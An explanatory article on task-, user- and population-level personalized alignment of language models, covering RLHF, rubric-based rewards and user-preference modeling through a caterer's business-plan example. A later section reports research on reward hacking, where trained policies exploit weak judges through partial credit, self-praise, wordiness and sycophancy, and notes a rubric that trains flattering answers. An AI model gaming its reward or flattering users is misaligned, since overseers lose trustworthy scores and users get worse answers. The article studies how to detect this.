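# Three meanings of personalized alignment: the task, the user and the population

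## What are the three things called personalized alignment?

In research on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), alignment means getting a model to behave the way people want. The standard methods mostly aim at one general idea of a good answer. Researchers usually call work that gives up this single standard personalized alignment, but they use the name for three different aims.

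Task-level alignment means judging an answer by criteria that fit the request, whoever makes it. User-level alignment means fitting answers to the preferences of one identified person, which the person states or the system learns from that person. Population-level alignment means fitting answers to a combination of many people's preferences, such as an average, a vote or a distribution. One answer will often satisfy all three. When it cannot, good evidence that a system achieves one aim may not show that it achieves another, so readers have to work out which aim a study measured.

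### How a model learns from preferences

The common starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees one request with two answers and picks the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the first model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

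Write x for the request, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for turning the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding a hundred points to every score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons.

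This formula has no term for the person who made the choice. If 70 of 100 raters pick the first answer, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The lead, and so the reward model, would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the first answer 70% of the time. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

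Scores can also come from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or another model uses to check an answer. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The answer must name exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and format them consistently, among other criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and used that rubric as the training reward.

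A user profile is stored information about a person, such as past chats, a summary or stated preferences, that the system gives to the model with the request. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a business consultant whose chats and reading habits show little patience for theory. When the consultant asks about blockchain, the system should prefer an answer that compares it to a shared digital notebook over one about cryptographic hashing.

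### Three scores

The task-level score of an answer is a weighted share of the criteria it meets:

S_task(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) · cⱼ(x, y), with weights that add up to 1

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The request determines both the criteria and their weights, so they stay the same when a different person makes the same request. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for models that work with images, uses a sum of this form, except that falling into a listed pitfall cancels the credit earned elsewhere. Whether the answer is right depends on the facts of the task, as judged by people competent to check them, such as an accountant for a set of accounts, and not on whether the user was pleased.

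User-level alignment needs a third input, the user u, which gives S_user(x, y, u). Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the reward this way and look for a separate best policy for each user. Guan and colleagues fill in the inside of the function. They rate an answer on several dimensions, such as length or technical depth, without reference to any user. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 on each dimension, and the score adds up weight times rating:

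S_user(x, y, u) = Σ_d p_d(u) · r_d(x, y)

The request and the ratings stay fixed, and only the weights change from person to person. Only the user u can judge whether the answer was right. If an expert disagrees with u about how blunt feedback should be, the expert counts here as another user with different weights.

In its simplest form, the population-level score averages the user-level ones:

S_pop(x, y) = Σᵤ a(u) · S_user(x, y, u), where a(u) is each person's share in the total

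A vote or a match to the whole spread of opinion could replace the sum. Guan and colleagues describe the target of ordinary alignment practice as something close to the sum, the expected value of individual preferences over all users. Even if the request and the counting rule stay fixed, the score changes when the population's membership changes or some members get more weight. No single member can overrule the result. Authority belongs to the population as a whole and, ultimately, to whoever chose the population and the rule. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask anyone who claims this kind of alignment to state whose preferences define success.

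S_task, S_pop and the ordinary reward model all take the same inputs, x and y. Readers therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a number came from checking the answer against the request or from pooling the tastes of hundreds of raters, and have to look at where the training data came from.

### One business plan, four answers

Suppose a caterer uploads a business plan and asks for feedback. She starts with $30,000, spends $20,000 a month and sends invoices for $25,000 a month, starting in the first month. The plan counts each invoice as cash on the day she sends it, so her projected balance rises to $35,000 after one month and $40,000 after two. But her customers pay after sixty days, so she actually has $10,000 left at the end of the first month and is $10,000 overdrawn at the end of the second.

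The task requires finding that error. A reasonable rubric might give a weight of 0.5 to spotting the payment delay, 0.3 to naming the month the money runs out and 0.2 to proposing a remedy. The caterer likes short, blunt answers, so her weights are +0.8 on brevity and −0.6 on warmth. Of the raters whose choices trained the reward model, 70 percent prefer feedback with a warm opening and do not check the arithmetic. Suppose a short, blunt answer rates 0.9 on brevity and 0.1 on warmth, and a long, warm one rates 0.3 on brevity and 0.9 on warmth. Four possible answers then score as follows.

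| Answer | Task score | This user's score | Raters who pick it over the opposite tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two blunt sentences that find the error and fix it | 1.0 | 0.66 | 30% |
| B. A warm page that finds the error and fixes it | 1.0 | −0.30 | 70% |
| C. A warm page that misses the error | 0 | −0.30 | 70% |
| D. Two blunt sentences that miss the error | 0 | 0.66 | 30% |

The task score does not distinguish A from B, because the rubric has no line about tone. The user's score does not distinguish A from D. She would choose A if somebody told her about the overdraft, but that information is in the plan, not in any record of her tastes. The raters' choices rank B and C equally. If the raters had done the accountant's work and checked the figures, they would presumably have preferred B, and the population-level score would have reflected the error.

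The pairs a researcher compares therefore determine what a test can show. A system that picks A over B for this caterer has shown some fit to her taste. Picking B over C shows that it can tell good feedback on a plan from bad, but not that it can fit her taste. Comparing A, the answer she ought to get, with C, a flattering one that is useless to her, can't separate these two abilities. A system could choose A because it found the error or because its profile of her contains the word "blunt", and the result would look the same.

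If the same caterer asks for a toast for her father's seventieth birthday, the cash-flow criteria no longer apply and warmth becomes part of the job. Her weight of −0.6 on warmth, which suits business feedback, would spoil the toast. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want a professional tone in technical discussions and empathy in casual ones. They add that most studies still hold a user's preferences constant across contexts, because letting them vary is hard to implement.

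### How the terms run together

In their survey, Xie and colleagues aim to cover adaptation to user preferences "across individuals, groups, and contexts", but their formula represents only the individual user, and any information about context has to be included in x. Developers use group data because a single person usually leaves too little feedback to learn from, so they add feedback from people who seem similar. This is still user-level alignment as long as the group's feedback is used to estimate the individual's preferences. It becomes population-level alignment when the aim is to satisfy the group's combined preference. Xie and colleagues don't specify where one becomes the other.

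The same survey also blurs the line between task and user. Xie and colleagues write that people who turn to a therapy chatbot may temporarily share a wish for it to act as a helpful therapist, and they class this as a preference common to a group of users. It could equally be a requirement of the task, since it would apply to anyone who made that request. Elsewhere they discuss reward models that take a context as an extra input, and they explain "personalized" as "context-conditioned". In that sense, the caterer's birthday toast would count as personalization even if the system didn't know who she was.

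*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines dependence on the task with dependence on the user. It addresses cases where values conflict, where people with a legitimate stake disagree, or where the model lacks information it needs. One of the seven pillars of its proposal is "Contextual & Personalized Alignment", which uses a single reward R(y | x, e, c), where e is a numerical summary of the user and c is the current context. The paper's example is whether an AI should generate violent content. The answer differs between a film director making a horror movie and a parent worried about children's viewing, but these two people also have different purposes. If the director asked what his own children should watch, he would need the parent's answer. The example therefore supports dependence on the task more than dependence on the user, and a reward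 that takes in both will fit the example whichever one matters.

They do treat the population separately, in pillars for representing plural values and for collective decisions. One of their test cases shows why this is useful. A product team can ship only one default tone for a support chatbot, but some users find gentle language patronizing, while users in distress find blunt feedback unsafe. The model under test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, recommended the gentle tone. The grader gave it only partial credit, in part because it offered no override and no path to personalization. Choosing the default is a population-level decision, and an override would let each user choose. A distressed user's safety is neither a population-level decision nor an individual choice, so the grading rules forbid treating tone as pure preference.

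Arguments for individual preferences can also mix differences between users with differences between tasks. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues partly from the example of an engineer debugging production code and a student learning to program, who differ primarily in the task they need done.

A method can combine user and task without confusing them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much a person cares about each of 19 basic values, such as security or achievement. A language model then rates how relevant each value is to the request, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score for each value, and the top two values steer the answer. Because the two numbers are separate, one can vary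 the person or the request alone and see what each contributes. If a request is purely factual, every value gets a 0 and the system leaves the answer unchanged. In their experiments, steering by the selected values matched users' profiles better than giving the model the full profile did. The method would not find the caterer's overdraft, since a payment delay is not a value, and the researchers score the logical quality of answers separately.

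Aligning a model with one user is also different from aligning it with a population. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works on representing human disagreement, treat personalization as a neighboring field and don't include it among the populations a model can represent. Their reason is that a population's preference is a weighted sum over its parts, and one user supplies a single term. Getting that term exactly right doesn't determine the other terms or the weights. A system that always gets the caterer's preferences right may still have nothing suitable for the 70 percent who like a warm opening.

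The inference also fails in the other direction, since a good match to a population does not imply a good match to anyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second gets the overall figure of 50 percent right but misses each group by 60 points. The case is hypothetical, so it shows only that this can happen.

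### A test for any claim

You can tell which aim a claim of personalized alignment concerns by changing the task, the user or the population, keeping the other two fixed, and checking whether the right answer changes.

- Does it change when the person changes? Give the same plan to a nervous first-time founder. If the system should now use a gentler tone because this founder prefers one, the claim is about user-level alignment. The month in which the money runs out is the same for both.
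- Does it change when the population changes? Recruit the raters in another country, or give the older ones more weight. Only a population-level target should move.
- Does it change when the request changes? Almost any answer does, so the thing to watch is the standard behind it. If feedback on a plan and a birthday toast call for different criteria whoever asks, the claim is about task-level alignment. If the system carries the same taste for brevity from one to the other, it is applying a user's preference.

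The changes are not always clearly separate, because a request can include facts about the person, such as an allergy mentioned in a question about dinner.

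## How is a model trained to judge each task by its own criteria?

For task-level alignment, developers can keep most of the RLHF procedure but replace the reward model learned from raters' choices with a rubric for each request. This extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a math answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats such a check as a rubric with a single item. Feedback on a business plan has no answer key, but a reader can still check for many of the things that make such feedback good.

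### From a request to a reward

The first step is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, but experts are too expensive for most training runs, so a language model usually writes them. *Rubrics as Rewards* gave a model each question and a reference answer, and asked it for criteria in four classes, which were essential, important, optional and pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because overcorrection is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why treatment starts with a partial dose, and fewer for details such as showing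 the calculation. An answer that used the formula and recommended 780 would earn the 5 points for the formula but not the 5 for the dose.

A judge, usually another language model, then checks the answer against each criterion and returns 1 or 0. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also allows half marks. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the judge is given only the answer and one criterion, without the request. It therefore can't check whether an answer "names the right month", so the criterion has to specify that the caterer's money runs out in the second month.

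The reward, R(x, y), is the task score S_task defined earlier, which is the summed weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. That version did best overall, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

Most of these projects update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same request, sixteen in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

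advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (average reward in the group)

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage a little more likely and the others a little less likely. A second term usually keeps the policy from drifting too far. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the overall goal as

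maximize: average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

### Two rubrics for one business plan

The earlier rubric for the caterer's plan had no line about tone. Suppose a new author writes a rubric with three criteria, giving a weight of 5 to finding the payment delay, 3 to proposing a fix and 1 to an encouraging tone. A second author gives the same criteria weights of 1, 1 and 5. If the policy writes the four earlier answers, A to D, GRPO treats them as follows.

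| Answer | Score, weights 5/3/1 | Advantage | Score, weights 1/1/5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blunt, finds the error and fixes it | 8/9 | +0.39 | 2/7 | −0.21 |
| B. Warm, finds the error and fixes it | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| C. Warm, misses the error | 1/9 | −0.39 | 5/7 | +0.21 |
| D. Blunt, misses the error | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

With the first author's weights, training makes A more likely and C less likely. With the second author's weights, it does the reverse, and the policy learns to encourage the caterer towards an overdraft. The judge makes no mistake in either case. B scores highest both times, so a developer who looked only at the best answer would not notice that the two rubrics train the policy differently.

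In practice, weights often matter less than this. When *Rubrics as Rewards* removed the importance labels from its medical rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9 percent. One likely reason the weights mattered so little is that most items in a medical rubric favor the same answers, so reweighting them changes few rankings. Weights decide which answer ranks higher when criteria favor different answers, as tone and arithmetic do for answers A and C.

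### What the training achieves

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. The comparison models learned from a judge's score out of ten, given without a rubric. The best rubric version beat them by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning to exploit that judge's errors. This is much less of a concern for the multiple-choice test.

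A smaller experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. When the judge gave a direct mark without a rubric, the trained model scored 23.9 percent, which rose to 31.7 percent when the judge could see a reference answer. Training with a rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0 percent, and training with one written from a reference answer gave 35.9 percent, about the same as the 34.8 percent from the physicians' own rubrics. A rubric alone therefore helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and the two together helped more than either.

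Weng and colleagues fix the standard before the policy writes anything. GPT-5 writes a rubric from the request alone, and another model turns explicit constraints, such as a word limit, into small programs that check them exactly. When an answer arrives, a judge model scores it on the rubric and separately gives an overall mark for quality. For a request with such constraints, the reward is

R = (s_rubric + s_code + α · s_overall) / (2 + α)

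where all three scores run from 0 to 1 and α sets the influence of the overall mark. The researchers tested the parts on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a scoring method picks out the better answer. The rubric alone scored 77.0, below the 80.0 that the same judge model reached with its overall mark alone. Together they reached 84.7, and the programs brought the total to 85.1.

The rubric looked better in training. In a comparison that changed only the reward, the rubric alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 40.3 to 47.2, and the full reward raised it to 49.9. On the writing benchmark among them, the model scored 57.9 with the rubric alone and 53.2 with the overall mark alone. The overall mark seems to capture things the rubric misses, but because it comes with no criteria, nobody can check whether it rewards what the task requires or reflects the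 judge model's biases.

Agreement with experts on requests not used in training is a more direct test of task-level alignment. Tkachenko and colleagues measured it in two ways. Their method starts with answers already written by a stronger and a weaker model. A language model reads the request and the stronger model's answers and drafts five rubrics. The method keeps the rubric whose criteria the stronger model passes more often than the weaker one by the widest margin. To find gaps in that rubric, the method generates a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might not catch. It also generates an answer that meets every criterion, so that a reviewing model can identify what is still missing. Finally, it deletes criteria that an evasive answer could meet or that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one.

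To test the generated rubrics, the researchers had eight models answer each request, then compared the ranking of the answers under the generated rubric with the ranking under an expert's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, against 0.393 for the best competing method. On HealthBench it was 0.388. This improves on earlier generators, but the rankings still differ a lot from those under the experts' rubrics.

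They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on generated rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench requests and graded it on 500 others, using the physicians' criteria. Its score rose 20.5 percent and ended 4.5 percent above that of the same model trained with the best competing rubrics. It kept that lead when two other judge models regraded the answers. This is good evidence of task-level alignment in medicine, because training used neither the test requests nor the physicians' criteria. But the rubric generator saw an expert's example answer for each training request, so the result doesn't show that a model can work out medical standards unaided.

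### Reward models that write their own principles

A developer can also leave the choice of criteria to the reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a request and one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer against those principles and scores it from 1 to 10. Running it several times produces different principles, and adding up the scores gives a finer-grained total. Because the model reads the answers before writing its principles, the principles can depend on the answers. If every answer to the caterer missed the payment delay, the model might compare them on tone and never mention cash. The rubrics of Weng and colleagues can't depend on the answers, because they exist before the answers do.

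Choosing good principles is difficult. In a preliminary test on hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with principles it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, the score rose to 77.8. This filtering used the answer key, so the gain shows how much well-chosen principles can help, but not whether GPT-4o could choose them on its own. They therefore trained a model to choose better principles, with a reward of +1 when it rated the labeled best answer highest and −1 when it didn't.

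In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training two models in a system called Rubric-ARM. One model writes a rubric from the request, and the other uses it to judge a pair of answers. Both receive a reward when the judge picks the answer that the dataset marks as preferred. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. A rival judge model chose an answer that discusses armed conflict and never mentions thumb wars. Rubric-ARM wrote a rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and correctly chose the other answer. It averaged 74.8 percent across a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.9 percent for the same underlying model when the researchers only prompted it to write rubrics and judge.

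Researchers disagree about how specific the criteria should be. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that four fixed criteria, such as being correct and concise, trained a worse model than rubrics written for each question, because they missed what the question called for. The instructions for Rubric-ARM instead require every item to be a universal principle, and any item that mentions a name, place, number or historical fact is "automatically invalid". Under that rule, a rubric for the caterer could require that the answer find errors in her figures, but not that it mention the sixty-day delay. The judge would then have to find the delay itself. A specific criterion would tell the judge what to look for, but only if the rubric's author had noticed the delay.

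The two results don't settle the question, because one project measured how good a trained policy became and the other measured how well a judge predicts preferences. The sample rubrics that Xu and colleagues print also break Rubric-ARM's own rule, since they mention thumb wars and one requires exactly two paragraphs containing the words "cloud storage" and "open-source".

### Missing criteria, gaming and the top of the scale

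A policy can score higher on its rubric while its answers get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The rubric may leave something out, or the judge may credit an answer for meeting criteria that it doesn't meet.

To see the effect of missing criteria, they trained a policy with a strong judge. Judges who used the rubric then preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Most of the criteria reward an answer for containing something, and few penalize it for adding something false. The researchers found that gains on such criteria came with longer answers that made more claims, though they report this only as a correlation. In the caterer's case, a policy could earn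 full marks by listing every danger a small firm might face, since the list would include the payment delay.

A policy can also learn to exploit its judge's errors, which is usually called gaming or reward hacking. At regular points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and had three stronger models check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same weaker judge, which is a further reason to treat its HealthBench result with some caution.

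The wrongly credited items fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement, when it never stated the required point, or when it was only roughly on the right topic. For example, a remark that cash flow can be tricky for caterers might count as identifying the payment delay. Other exploits influence the judge's general impression of the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, wordiness and sycophancy.

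Researchers can't detect gaming from a high training score alone, so they need a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and looks for the point where the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger model's fall. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would give higher scores throughout, but that could not make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and the test will miss any weakness that both judges share.

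Even an honest judge with a sensible rubric may fail to tell excellent answers from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why this does so much damage. The policy that best meets the training goal above gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1.0 gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that scores 0.5. The more training favors high rewards, the more the policy's behavior depends on the few answers at the top. If the reward misranks those, the policy concentrates on the wrong ones. In calculations that assume the true quality of answers is evenly spread, a reward that reversed the order of the best answers gave acceptable results early on, but the results then collapsed. A reward that ranked only the top tenth correctly came close to the ideal once the policy had moved a moderate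 distance from its starting point.

Ordinary rubrics are weak at separating strong answers. On pairs of answers from a stronger model, rubrics written from the request alone agreed with the reference judge, GPT-4.1, only 40.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent on pairs from a weaker model. Two good answers often meet all the same criteria, and ties counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model compare the two highest-scoring answers and write a criterion that separates them, then repeat the process. For a patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion was that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Four rounds raised agreement on strong answers to between 48 and 49 percent. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so some of this agreement may come from using the same model as both writer and judge. But HealthBench scores, which are based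 on physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, and the decline in long training runs began much later.

### Whose criteria are they?

None of this training fits the model to a person, because R(x, y) has no term for the user. The caterer would choose A over B, but B scores higher on both rubrics above because the people who wrote them included an encouraging tone as a criterion. Developers can instead write a rubric for one user, but they then need information about that user, and the aim becomes user-level alignment.

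A rubric can still include its author's own preferences without marking them as preferences. The writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggest empathy and style as possible criteria alongside factual correctness. Those in *Chasing the Tail* tell the model to give a criterion the top weight if the user would be frustrated by an answer that failed it, so the model has to imagine a user. Tkachenko and colleagues favor criteria that GPT-5.1 passes more often than a much smaller model does. Most of these criteria probably track quality, but one that rewards a harmless habit of GPT-5.1, such as closing with a summary, could be favored too. Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that "expert taste" drives judgments of quality in these fields and advise having experts revise every generated rubric.

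DeepSeek-GRM and Rubric-ARM can also learn the preferences of a population. Their training rewards criteria that reproduce the labels in a preference dataset, and those labels may pool the choices of many raters. If most raters like a warm opening, the rubric writer earns reward for adding a line about warmth, which then looks like any other requirement of the task. A high score for predicting the labels is evidence that the model matches the raters' preferences, but it supports a claim of task-level alignment only if the raters were competent to judge the task and checked the answers.

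Expert criteria also reflect the people who write them. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written example answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the benchmark's physician-written criteria. Physicians evidently ask for different things in a checklist than people include in their answers, and HealthBench scores answers by the checklist.

The choice of rubric writer can affect scores on particular kinds of question more than the overall score. Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, as the rubric writer and kept everything else the same, including the judge. The overall score of the rubric-only reward fell slightly, from 77.0 to 75.0. Its score on safety questions rose from 84.1 to 87.5, but its score on the part of the benchmark that tests ties between acceptable answers fell from 91.8 to 80.9.

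## How is a model fitted to one user's preferences?

Unlike grading answers against a task rubric, fitting them to the caterer requires information about her, and a system usually has very little. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) often had only 5 to 15 comparisons per person, while its shared reward models trained on tens of thousands. Most methods therefore combine one person's limited data with patterns learned from everyone else.

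### Estimating a user's weights

Many methods compute a user's score in the same way:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = Σₖ w_u,k · φₖ(x, y)

This is the weighted sum from S_user, where w_u holds user u's weights on K shared features φ(x, y). Nobody has to name these features in advance. *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, is one example. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how a language model first turns the request and answer into a long list of numbers. Training on all users' choices then finds K useful combinations of those numbers, and only the weights on these combinations are personal. PReF, from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues' *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), uses the same kind of factorization. A learned feature need not match any named quality, so a developer may not be able to tell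 from the weights that the caterer dislikes warmth.

The Bradley–Terry model links the weights to her choices:

P(u picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)))

As in ordinary reward-model training, the best weights are those that make the user's actual choices most probable. Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, each either 0 or 1, and the caterer has made seven choices. In four, the answers were equally warm but one was short and one long, and she picked the short one three times. In the other three, the answers were equally long, and she picked the cooler one twice. The best weight on brevity satisfies σ(w) = 3/4, which gives ln 3, or about 1.10. The best weight on warmth is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. (Weights fitted this way can be any size, unlike her earlier +0.8 and −0.6.) The model can now predict a kind of choice she has never faced, between a short, warm answer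 and a long, cool one. The short, warm answer scores 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 points higher, so she should pick it about 60 percent of the time.

In real comparisons, the answers usually differ in more than one way. Suppose that the shorter answer was always the cooler one, and that she picked it three times out of four. Her choices then determine only the difference between the two weights, which is 1.10. She may like brevity and not care about warmth, or dislike warmth and not care about length. Under the first explanation, she would pick a short, warm answer over a long, cool one 75 percent of the time, and under the second, 25 percent. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. To solve it, she needs to compare answers that differ in only one of the two respects, since more comparisons of the same kind would not separate the explanations.

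If she picked the short answer all four times, a larger weight would always fit better, so the estimate would grow without limit. Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights. For example, subtracting w²/2 from the log-probability of her choices gives a weight of about 1.04 and a 74 percent chance that she picks the short answer next time. With so few choices, the penalty affects the estimate about as much as the data do. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which works on image generation, writes each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, and limits the deviation. This keeps the weights of a user with few choices close to the shared weights instead of close to zero.

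### User vectors and prototypes

Fitting weights separately for every new user takes no account of which tastes tend to go together. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to do the estimating. In variational preference learning (VPL), the encoder reads a few of a person's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over a user vector z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximizes

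average of log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards vectors that predict the person's choices. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed starting distribution p so that a few comparisons do not produce an overconfident estimate.

Because the encoder returns a distribution, the system can measure how uncertain it is about z and ask the questions whose answers would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, questions chosen this way gave the same performance with half as many answers. For a chatbot, Poddar and colleagues imagine a new user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey. Methods that store only one best estimate of the weights lack this measure of uncertainty, a weakness that *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026)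 tries to fix.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user as a mixture of K prototypes that the system learns from everyone's data. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible answers, and the user's own ideal is a weighted average of these points. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. An answer scores higher the closer it is to the user's ideal. The caterer might be 80 percent the blunt prototype and 20 percent the chatty one. For a new user, the prototypes stay fixed and the system learns only the K weights.

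With ten comparisons per new user, PAL predicted new users' choices almost as well as those of users in the training data. But in the dataset, a version of the Reddit TL;DR summaries, preferences were defined by length, with a majority of users preferring the longer summary and a minority the shorter. PAL therefore only had to use the ten comparisons to identify which of two groups a user belonged to. A mixture of prototypes also cannot represent someone whose tastes lie outside the prototypes' range, however many comparisons that person provides.

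### Profiles written in words

Another option is a user profile written as text. To imitate ChatGPT's memory, Ryan and colleagues had a model write one to five insights about the user after each interaction and add them all to later prompts. This needs no training, and the user can read and correct the profile. But facts about a user are not the same as preferences. Knowing that a user runs a catering business helps a model answer her questions, but is little help in predicting how she likes to hear bad news. The memory made some models better at predicting users' choices and the smallest model slightly worse.

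SynthesizeMe keeps information about a user only if it helps predict her choices. A language model reads two answers the user has compared, predicts which one she picked and explains why. The method discards the explanations that came with wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on different samples of her choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it held back. The model then uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of what she likes. Finally, the method selects the past choices that are most informative when combined with the persona, and puts both in the prompt.

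The researchers also checked whether the personas described the right people. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement came from the same person. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini matched 56 percent of the true pairs and 46 to 47 percent of random ones. The personas contain some information specific to the individual, but much of their content would also fit other people.

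Weaker models are worse at inferring a person's preferences. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built preference data for 50 famous people, using GPT-4 to predict which answers each would prefer. They then had a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 each infer a person's background and preferences from a few examples. The smaller model's descriptions scored 0.23 for shared wording with a good description of the right person and 0.22 with one of somebody else. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.29 and 0.26.

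### A rubric for one person

The profile can be a rubric. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from texts the user has written. A model reads a sample of them and proposes criteria, each about a single trait of style, structure or content. The method, PARL, then checks every criterion against every text in the sample and drops any criterion that holds for too few of them. The strictest setting keeps only criteria that hold for every text. A new answer's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

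Reinforcement learning then improves the model that writes the rubrics. The model receives a higher reward when a text the user wrote outscores imitations by other personalization methods. The reward formula multiplies together one term for each imitation, σ(κ · (S(real) − S(imitation))), where κ sets how sensitive the term is to the difference in scores. An imitation that scores the same as the real text multiplies the product by 1/2.

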